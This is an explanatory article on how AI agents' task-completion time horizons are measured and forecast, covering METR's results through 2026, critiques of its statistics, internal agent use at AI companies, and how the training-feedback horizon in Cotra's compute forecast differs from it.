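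For the same reason, a manager can't delegate every task shorter than the horizon to an AI. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. He also warns against assuming that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

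### Results from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and reported that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A later version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and estimated the doubling time at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Extrapolating this trend, Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

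They also read through a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 had failed 12 times out of 31 by repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did so in only 2 of 32 failures. Its most common fault was giving up too early, which accounted for half of them. (The comparison slightly flatters neither model, since o1's failures came on harder tasks.)

METR has since published much longer horizons:

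| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

These readings are not strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, dropped some flawed tasks, added longer ones and brought the total to 228. It also made recent progress look faster. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about 3.3 times a year using the old doubling time and about ten times using the new estimate for recent models. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

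#### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast how long the longest time horizon measured by METR would be at the end of the year. The longest then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so her median forecast was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

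Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and its time horizon was measured at about 12 hours. By March 5, Cotra considered her forecast much too low. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She put more weight on the individual results. The suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

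#### Running out of long tasks

The 66-hour upper limit shows how imprecise the estimate becomes when an agent can complete nearly all the tasks in the test. Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. In the invented example, the agent's failures on the 16-hour tasks limit how long the estimated horizon can be. If the agent passed those too, the results would fit a horizon of 30 hours about as well as one of 300.

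On May 8, 2026, METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra had suspected in March that her colleagues might struggle to write tasks hard enough to remain useful through the year.

METR's update of November 20, 2026 uses a harder suite, whose longest tasks would take a person about 200 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is again a tenfold increase each year, so the update shows no sign of the predicted slowdown. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.1 to 4.9 months, which means horizons could be growing anywhere from about fiftyfold to about fivefold a year. Even the slow end is faster than the original seven-month trend.

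The new suite also includes open-ended tasks, on which models did much worse where success depended on judgment.

### The slope is firmer than the level

Critics have often objected that individual measurements are too uncertain to mean much, and METR largely agrees. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote in the METR note that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

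The trend is more reliable because errors tend to affect every model in the same direction. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for their length, all the horizons come out too long, but the time between doublings stays about the same. A similar argument applies to errors in human timing. Task lengths in the original suite span a factor of about 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two and got the shortest ones right, the true range would be one doubling narrower, which would change the estimated doubling time by about 8%.

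*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests more fully whether uncertainty in task lengths affects the trend. METR's method treats each task length as exactly known, although some lengths come from very few attempts and others from estimates. ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

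The horizons moved much more. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts made them 28% to 47% longer. If someone gives up after six hours, the task takes that person more than six hours, but METR's method discards this information. Kwa defends this by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

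METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional and make progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

The argument from a wide range is also weaker over short periods. A twofold error is small beside 13 doublings, but METR currently estimates that horizons double only about three times a year, so the same error could badly distort a claim about the last twelve months. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, argues that because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, a consistent error in estimating them could misstate how much progress accelerated in 2025. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the task lengths in Time Horizon 1.1 are based on an expert's judgment. The evidence for a steady exponential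 since 2019 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a recent change of pace.

### Does every doubling mean the same thing?

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, so going from three minutes to 30 should add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data.

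They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from which questions each student got right. Here the students were 26 AIs and the questions were METR's 228 tasks. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to show how a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans.

The line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were scarcely harder for AIs. A fairly small improvement could therefore take a model from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. The revision mainly affects GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of about two to 15 minutes, and some of their revised estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

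The new curves also better predicted results on tasks the researchers had left out of the fitting, by all 12 scores they used. The researchers don't dispute, however, that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

One of their results unexpectedly supports METR's chart. They plotted each AI's estimated ability, which is not measured in units of time, and stretched the scale to match METR's. The two sets of points were almost identical. METR's line seems to track a general ability at these tasks quite well, even in the range where human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

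Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does. One degree is always the same difference in temperature, but nothing guarantees that one more doubling of the horizon, or ten more points on a benchmark, is always the same amount of improvement. If he is right, the horizon is still growing exponentially in hours of human work, but it doesn't follow that AI capability is growing exponentially. METR said in its original announcement, in March 2025, that capabilities were growing very rapidly "in some sense", and that it was unclear how this related to real-world impact.

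The problem could get worse as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian, who worked with tasks of up to 30 hours, warn that difficulty may level off or rise sharply beyond that point, and that a method that assumes a straight line would not detect either change. Their paper came out a month before METR extended its suite to tasks of up to 200 hours.

Cotra expects a change because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but a month-long software project splits fairly well into pieces, and a project that takes years of work almost always has to be split. She compares such projects to an elementary-school test with 100 questions, which amounts to 100 separate tasks of 30 seconds each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing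 it.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since breaking up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But a 200-hour task may not be ten times as demanding as a 20-hour one if it can be even partly split into shorter tasks. One of her METR colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by how long they would take a large team.

An AI that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon, so at some point the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially. Nobody knows when that would happen or how sharply growth would speed up. According to Kwa, changing the one parameter that controls this speed-up in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

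### Other kinds of work

A model's measured horizon depends on the kind of task. METR applied its method to other fields and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. An agent with a two-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only one to three minutes for that work. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

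METR replies that the growth trend generalizes across domains better than the length of the horizon does. It found roughly exponential growth in the other domains too, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude at any given time.

In some fields the method doesn't work, because human time barely predicts success. Nguyen and Fithian mention video understanding, where METR found only a weak relationship. Kwa points to OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, which consists of real freelance software jobs. The price of a job should reflect the hours of work involved, but it had no correlation with a model's success rate, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

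Ordinary jobs also differ from METR's tasks in ways that favor people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both, with no plateau on the messier ones.

Prior knowledge makes a bigger difference. When METR timed people on a small set of real coding jobs from its own projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A job that takes an experienced employee a morning can therefore count as several days' work on METR's scale.

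### Agents at work inside AI companies

The clearest evidence outside benchmarks comes from AI developers, whose staff now delegate much of their work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23% of delegated two- to four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October.

Results vary widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). OpenAI had also disclosed in September how often people intervene in longer jobs. According to Fortune (2026), people had to intervene at least once in most of the successful jobs on which agents spent four to eight hours. Fortune's wording suggests that those hours are the agents' own running time, so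 they do not directly measure a horizon in METR's sense.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) took the new data as proof that the famous charts are misleading. He compared horizons at 80% success. METR had no measurements for the models, so he used estimates extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the most advanced models on September 1, he estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

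Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them. He also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would suggest.

His critics questioned whether the Epoch index was the right measure. The objection has some force, particularly against the larger ratio. With the usual gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of well over 100 hours. Time Horizon 1.1 had no tasks anywhere near that long, so the ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's records with a projection.

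Others suggested that Anthropic, which has published much less about its internal use, might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the gap at the frontier, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with estimates for those same models.

A further objection is that METR removes broken tasks from its suite, whereas employees may ask for things that nobody could do. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such requests. If 15% of requests at every length were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

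The difference between contractors and maintainers may matter more than any of these. If OpenAI's staff judge a task's length by how long they would need themselves, METR's contractors might take five to 18 times as long. A 33-fold gap would then shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold. The messiness of real work could plausibly account for the rest, but nobody has measured whether it does.

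The internal figures also suggest that task length affects success less in real work than in METR's tests. If the two to four hours are hours of human work, as Naam's comparison assumes, a 46% success rate puts OpenAI's 50% horizon at roughly two hours. That is about ten times his 12-minute figure for 80% success, whereas on METR's tasks the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents must be failing at a fair number of short jobs for reasons that have little to do with their length.

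This also affects how fast progress looks. On a curve with β = 1, an agent that goes from 23% to 46% on tasks of a fixed length has nearly tripled its 50% horizon. Over the seven months from March to October, that is one doubling every 4.6 months, within METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Two data points can't establish a trend, and employees may have changed what they delegate as they learned what agents do well. But slow growth at 80% success and fast growth at 50% can both be real, if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing some short ones.

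## Why one horizon cannot be converted into the other

The two horizons cannot be converted into each other, even though both are given in seconds, hours or years. Miles can be converted into kilometers because both measure distance, but the two horizons are properties of different things, count different things and measure time differently. Forecasters also treat the training-feedback horizon as a requirement and the task-completion time horizon as an achievement.

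### A "type error"

A few months after Cotra released her draft, Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, disagreed in a forum thread about whether a training-feedback horizon is a property of a model or of a task. Kokotajlo doubted that a transformative model would need a long horizon, because GPT-3 had learned so much "despite having a very short horizon length". Shah replied that "horizon length of GPT-3" felt like a type error, a programmer's term for using the wrong kind of object, such as taking the square root of a name. He thought a horizon belongs to a task, and GPT-3 can do many tasks.

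GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens, so Shah reasoned that no task it did could have a horizon longer than that. Its training covered 300 billion tokens, or more than 100 million stretches of that length, so Shah expected it to manage some tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens. At four tokens per subjective second, 2,048 tokens is about eight and a half minutes, whereas Cotra had put GPT-3's horizon at about one second. The estimate can therefore change by a factor of about 500 depending on what the horizon is taken to be a property of.

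Kokotajlo had also suggested that humans have a horizon of about a second, since the brain updates constantly. Shah again objected that the horizon is a property of the task, not of the learning algorithm.

Kokotajlo then quoted Cotra's definition. To him it plainly meant the number of subjective seconds per sample during training. A model has an actual training run, with an actual average, so "the horizon length of model X" made more sense to him than the horizon length of a task. Shah granted that the wording allowed this. He thought Cotra had in mind a model trained for a single transformative task, in which case the two readings agree, and that her report hardly dealt with pre-training. (This is a little unfair, since her customer-service example begins with it.)

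But Shah still wanted the horizon to be a property of tasks. He argued that a forecaster should expect human-level summarizing and a human-level personal assistant to arrive at different times, even if both start from the same pre-trained model, and he saw no other term in Cotra's formula that could account for the difference. Kokotajlo said he would "70% defer" to Shah on what "horizon" meant, and they found they disagreed less than they had thought. Kokotajlo put 50% on short horizons and 20% on medium ones, while Shah put 30% on short and 40% on medium.

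Kokotajlo's reading fits the formula better, because the formula multiplies H by the number of samples in the whole run, so H has to be an average over that run. Shah's reading is better suited to forecasters, who want to know how much harder one ability is to train than another. But it is vulnerable to Epoch's objection that most of a run may be pre-training at a much shorter horizon. Saying that the horizon belongs to a "training problem" covers both readings, since a training problem includes the task and the way the trainer gives feedback on it.

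H does not describe what GPT-3 can do after training, on either reading. METR's horizon does describe a trained agent, so it makes sense to speak of GPT-2's horizon, which is two seconds. That is close to the one subjective second Cotra gave for next-token prediction, but only by coincidence, and GPT-4's horizon is no longer close to one second.

### One debugging job on four clocks

Suppose a skilled contractor takes four hours to find and fix a bug. An agent fixes the same bug by processing 200,000 tokens, counting each token once, and making 50 edits, with a 12-second test after each. The agent processes 100 tokens per second of clock time, and four tokens count as one subjective second. These numbers are invented for illustration, although the last is in line with Cotra's three or four words per second.

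| Clock | Reading | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 4 hours | Timing a different person |
| Agent's clock time | About 43 minutes | Faster chips or slower tests |
| Tokens processed | 200,000 | A wordier model |
| Subjective seconds | 50,000 (about 14 hours) | A different assumed reading speed |

METR expresses its horizon only in human working time. Kwa, writing for METR (2026), described it as an amount of serial human labor, meaning work that one person does step after step.

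The agent spends about 33 of its 43 minutes processing and 10 waiting for tests. Chips twice as fast would cut the total only to about 27 minutes, because the tests would take as long as before. In *The Window is One Work Week*, prerat points out that builds and tests run at the same speed for an agent as for a person, and that an agent waiting for its user isn't running at all. Agents also save time by doing less. METR explains that they often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error, and that they have less to look up.

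Coding agents themselves confuse the time a job takes a person with the time it takes them. *coding agents sense of time* describes agents that estimate a job in weeks and then finish it in minutes. It gives two reasons. Their training data contains people's estimates of how long people take, and a model has information about the order of its tokens but not about how much clock time has passed between them.

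The conversion rate between tokens and subjective seconds is a convention, and people have chosen different ones. prerat starts from a speaking speed of 150 words a minute. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that is 3.3 tokens a second, and the debugging job lasts nearly 17 subjective hours instead of 14. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* assumes 20 tokens for each second of a person's work, which would shorten the job to less than three hours.

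Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested how well models answer questions without first writing out their reasoning. It measured each question's difficulty by the time a person needs and by the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes on the first measure and about 1,500 tokens on the second. Dividing the tokens by the time gives an intermediate rate of roughly eight tokens per second of human time. The rate for ordinary attempts is probably higher, because Redwood used the shortest ones.

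No single conversion rate would work for tasks of every length. The commenter who assumed 20 tokens a second plotted a hypothetical human on METR's chart of performance against tokens and compared real models with it. With few tokens, the models made no progress. With more, they improved about as fast as the human or faster, and then much more slowly, as if they had reached the limit of their competence on the harder tasks.

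### The same job with different feedback

The length of H depends on how the trainer gives feedback. It can be written as

H = (T / r) × n

where T is the number of tokens in one attempt, r is the number of tokens per subjective second, and n is the number of attempts it takes to get one usable piece of feedback. When feedback arrives several times during an attempt, n is a fraction. Human working time doesn't appear in the equation. For the debugging job, T is 200,000 and r is 4:

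| Feedback | n | H in subjective seconds | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every token | 1/200,000 | 0.25 | 4 hours |
| A test after each of 50 edits | 1/50 | 1,000 (about 17 minutes) | 4 hours |
| One pass or fail at the end | 1 | 50,000 (about 14 hours) | 4 hours |
| One pass or fail, with ten attempts needed to detect an improvement | 10 | 500,000 (about 6 days) | 4 hours |

The trainer could get feedback on every token by having the model predict the transcript of a session in which an expert fixed the bug. This feedback is plentiful, but imitating the expert is only a proxy for fixing bugs, so the true horizon is longer than a quarter of a second.

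Testing after each edit has a similar weakness. If the bug has three causes, the program may keep failing until the agent has removed the last one, making the first two correct edits look useless. The figure of 1,000 seconds depends on every test giving some information about the edit before it.

When a job is graded only with a single pass or fail, the agent has to finish all of it before getting any feedback, and one result may be mostly luck. Assuming that ten attempts are enough is optimistic. If two versions of the model each made ten attempts, only a large improvement, from a success rate of roughly 30% to 70%, would be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 200 attempts per version, which would make H 10 million subjective seconds, or nearly four months.

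This bug could therefore fall under any of Cotra's three anchors, even though the contractor needs four hours in every case. Feedback on every token puts H below her short range, a test after each edit puts it at the border between short and medium, a single pass or fail puts it in the medium range, and 200 attempts put it in the long range.

The human time can also change while H stays the same. Based on METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, someone who already maintained the code might fix this bug in 13 to 48 minutes. The model would still process the same tokens and get the same feedback.

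### A requirement and an achievement

In Cotra's formula, a longer H means that training takes more compute, so anyone hoping to train the model wants H to be short. METR's horizon measures what an agent has accomplished, so developers want it to be long. A forecaster can estimate H for a model that nobody has built, as Cotra did, but METR needs an agent to test before it can measure a task-completion horizon.

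David Rein, a METR researcher, said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR wanted a "Y-axis" for tracking progress over a longer period than any single benchmark covers. H would be useless for this because language models from GPT-2 onward have all been pre-trained to predict the next token. A chart of their pre-training H would be nearly flat, at about one subjective second, even as their abilities changed enormously.

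Shortening the training-feedback horizon, H, doesn't immediately improve the agent. If a trainer replaces the final pass-or-fail result with a test after each edit, H falls from 50,000 subjective seconds to 1,000, but the change alone doesn't make the agent better at debugging. The agent may learn faster afterward, but how much it improves depends on what the tests reveal and how long training continues.

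### The same feedback with different measured horizons

The task-completion horizon can grow while the training-feedback horizon stays fixed. It rose about 120-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 to four minutes for GPT-4, mostly because the models were larger and learned to predict the next token of much more text. Feedback still arrived at every token. This is consistent with Cotra's formula, where model size is a separate term, P.

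A model's task-completion horizon also depends on how people run it after training. Redwood measured a horizon of three minutes for GPT-5.5 when it couldn't write out its reasoning. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when it could reason and use tools. The two teams used different tasks, so the ratio between these figures isn't exact, but better training feedback for GPT-5, the weaker model, can't explain a gap this large. A scaffold that allows more tokens can also lengthen the horizon, up to a point. According to one commenter's reading of the curves in METR's report on GPT-5, GPT-4o levels off at around ten minutes however many tokens it gets, whereas GPT-5 passes two hours.

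METR found that the same model's time horizon can be 40 to 100 times shorter on work that depends on looking at a screen than on software work. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics are harder for AIs than for people, while AIs can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

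Changing the required success rate changes the horizon, even on the same test. Raising it from 50% to 80% cuts GPT-5's horizon to 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR also found that agents do substantially worse when a reviewer judges their work as a whole than when a program checks it, so a stricter grader would shorten the same agent's horizon on the same work.

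A model's task-completion time horizon can change without the model being retrained and without any change to the tasks or scoring. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that limits how closely the fitted curve follows the data. According to METR (2026), the correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that errors in human timing can have a larger effect than this.

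### Don't long tasks have late feedback?

It usually takes longer to find out whether a month-long project worked than whether an hour-long one did. If long tasks tend to have late feedback, the two horizons should be correlated, and a rough statistical conversion might be good enough for forecasting even though their definitions differ.

The correlation does hold when the trainer scores only finished work and nothing else varies, because n and r in the equation then stay fixed and H rises with the number of tokens per attempt. The agent in the example uses 50,000 tokens for each hour of human work. At that rate, with a single pass-or-fail score at the end, a two-hour bug has an H of 25,000 subjective seconds and an eight-hour bug has an H of 100,000.

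Cotra gave an even clearer example when a reader asked why data needs should grow in proportion to H. She imagined inserting a blank screen between every two frames of an Atari game, and expected this to double the compute needed for training. If the frames still appear at the same speed, the game also takes a person twice as long to play.

Designing a new evaluation for AI models is a real example of long work with slow feedback, since an expert has to judge whether the result is any good. Kinniment and colleagues included this task in their November update, and METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. One result can't show that slow feedback was the reason, but the objection is most plausible for this kind of task.

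Even a perfect correlation of this sort wouldn't let us convert one horizon into the other, because it relates H to the length of the training tasks, not to what the trained agent can do. Two developers could train different models on the same four-hour bugs, with the same pass or fail at the end and therefore much the same H. Yet one agent might end up with a 30-minute task-completion horizon and the other with a 20-hour one. Human time also translates unevenly into difficulty for AIs, as Nguyen and Fithian found, so the same improvement in ability can multiply the task-completion horizon by very different amounts.

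H and task length are also probably only loosely correlated across tasks. In the debugging example, changing only the feedback multiplied H by two million. That is more than the factor of 720,000 between METR's shortest task, which took one second in its first suite, and its longest, which takes about 200 hours in its latest.

A long task can easily have a shorter H than a short task. In METR's eight-hour task of speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, a trainer can time the program after every edit and see at once whether it got faster. If the agent processes 400,000 tokens and times the program 200 times, H is 500 subjective seconds, half the H of the four-hour bug fix with a test after each edit. Some timings will mislead, since a good redesign may slow the program down before it speeds it up, but feedback would have to be far worse for H to approach the length of the whole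 task.

The opposite case is a loan officer who takes ten minutes to decide on an application. Suppose a small change to a model would cut the default rate on its approved loans from 5% to 4%. Telling this improvement from chance would take about 3,400 approved loans with each version. At ten subjective minutes per application, ignoring rejected ones, that is about two million subjective seconds, or 24 days, for each version. H is thousands of times longer than the task because the effect of each decision is hard to distinguish from luck. The borrowers may take years to repay, but this delay doesn't add to H, because the model processes nothing during it.

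## How training feedback can change the measured horizon

The two horizons can't be converted into each other, but training feedback may affect the measured horizon. An agent rewarded in training for finishing four-hour jobs might be able to do longer jobs than one rewarded only for single edits. But very quick feedback could also help an agent get further through a long job, by teaching it to make fewer mistakes at each step.

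### Too little practice at long tasks

The AI Futures Project attributes agents' trouble with long tasks to a lack of practice. It guesses that training is perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Companies favor short tasks because they are easy to grade and take little time or compute, whereas no model can practice founding a company a billion times a day. People practice long tasks while growing up, by writing term papers, finishing video games and keeping up friendships.

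The post concedes that a company could make a model write more term papers than any human ever has, but argues that people have two other advantages. Evolution has shaped them through hundreds of millions of years of long pursuits, such as finding mates, and they learn from few examples. A neural network needs very many examples, and playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours.

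If this is right, agents should do worse on a long task than their success at its separate parts would suggest, because they have been trained on the parts but not on keeping track of the whole task. Training a model on longer tasks, with everything else unchanged, should lengthen its measured horizon. Measured horizons should also stay short in fields where nobody can grade long work cheaply.

Training on long tasks can't be the only way to lengthen the measured horizon. Measured horizons grew about 120-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while nearly all the training still consisted of predicting the next token.

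### How small gains at each step add up

Suppose a job has N steps, the agent must get every one right, and it gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of finishing the job is p^N, which falls to 50% when N = ln 0.5 / ln p. If each step would take a person two minutes, the horizon depends on p like this:

| Success at each step | Steps at 50% success | Human working time |
|---|---|---|
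| 99% | 69 | 2.3 hours |
| 99.5% | 138 | 4.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 | 23 hours |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the task-completion horizon ten times longer. Training feedback on single steps could produce the whole gain. The accumulation of errors over many steps could also explain METR's observation that agents have more trouble stringing actions together than with the actions themselves, since an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps looks competent at each one but still fails most 100-step tasks.

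Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* applies this idea to METR's data without having to define a step. Ord supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Then

Success rate = 2^(−t / T50)

where t is the task's human working time and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

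The formula also gives the 80% horizon. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

t / T50 = −log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.32

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Both should double at the same rate, as METR found, because halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of success.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. But the other models' ratios are also below 0.32. Kwa and colleagues reported a four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons, which gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.25. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes and 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes give a ratio of 0.18.

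Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had added one parameter, k, to the model:

Success rate = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

This is Ord's original formula when k is 1. If k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Every model had a k significantly below 1, and the values clustered around 0.6.

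The two formulas and METR's logistic curve give quite different predictions away from the 50% horizon:

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Logistic curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| Success at twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success at eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

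The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the falling-rate formula, and it doesn't require a task to be a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like a chess player's rating. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon h "beats" a task of length t with probability h / (h + t), which is the logistic curve with β = 1. Longer tasks are then harder, whether or not they have more places to go wrong. Success rates alone can't show whether this model or the chain-of-steps model is right, but the choice matters for training, because the chain model suggests making each step more reliable while the rating model suggests training on harder problems.

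A strict version of the practice explanation predicts that agents do much worse once a task runs longer than any they trained on, so their failure rate should rise as the task goes on. The measured rate falls, but this is weaker evidence against the strict version than it looks. As Ord noted in 2025, a collection that mixes easy and hard tasks will show a falling rate even if the rate is constant within each task. The mixing could also hide a modest rise.

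A more informative result is that k stayed much the same over the years while the failure rate dropped throughout the task, which is what better single steps would produce. If newer models had learned from long practice to keep their place and recover from mistakes, k should have moved toward the human value of about 0.37. However, the estimates for individual models are noisy. Ord was sure that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a k closer to the human value, because it had an excellent 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% horizon. He was puzzled when its k turned out to be similar to the other models'.

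Even the human figure is uncertain. People in METR's tests succeeded on about 50% of 90-minute tasks. A constant failure rate would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they managed over 20%. They may be better than agents at fixing earlier mistakes, or the figure may come from averaging people of different ability, which produces the same pattern.

#### Slips or missing skills?

Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task agree far more often than one would predict from the model and the task's length. If agents failed long tasks through random slips, the results would often differ between runs. On a task with a 50% chance of success, six independent runs would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

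Agents therefore seem to fail many tasks because they lack a skill the task requires. A longer task is more likely to require such a skill, so success still falls with length. If missing skills are the cause, training on a wide variety of short tasks could lengthen the horizon by teaching them.

### When one error leads to another

The p^N calculation assumes that an early mistake doesn't make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. At each turn, the model received more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

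Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models kept going for more turns than smaller ones. But accuracy at each turn declined as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best openly available model in the main test, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The length of the text explained only part of the decline. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes afterward.

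Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. They could also complete far more steps in one turn, more than 1,000 in GPT-5's case. One plausible reason is the kind of feedback they had in training. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting how a text will continue, and a text full of errors tends to continue with more errors. An outcome reward gives no credit for continuing the errors.

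Outcome rewards could also teach a model to recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 2% of steps and fixes half of its mistakes. Each step then has a 1% chance of ruining the job, and the 50% horizon is 69 steps. If the agent learns to fix 90% of its mistakes while making just as many, the horizon rises to about 350 steps. Transcripts of experts working smoothly contain few mistakes to learn from, whereas an agent practicing whole tasks makes its own and gets the reward only if it fixes them. Consistent with this, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 often repeated failed actions and the reasoning model o1 rarely did.

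### Training on longer episodes

*h1*, which uses chains of grade-school math problems, comes closest to separating gains in single-problem accuracy from gains in the ability to carry results forward through a longer chain. Performance on the chains depended on more than single-problem accuracy, and training on them improved both abilities. The gains also carried over to harder problems that were not chains of easier ones, including problems from the AIME competition.

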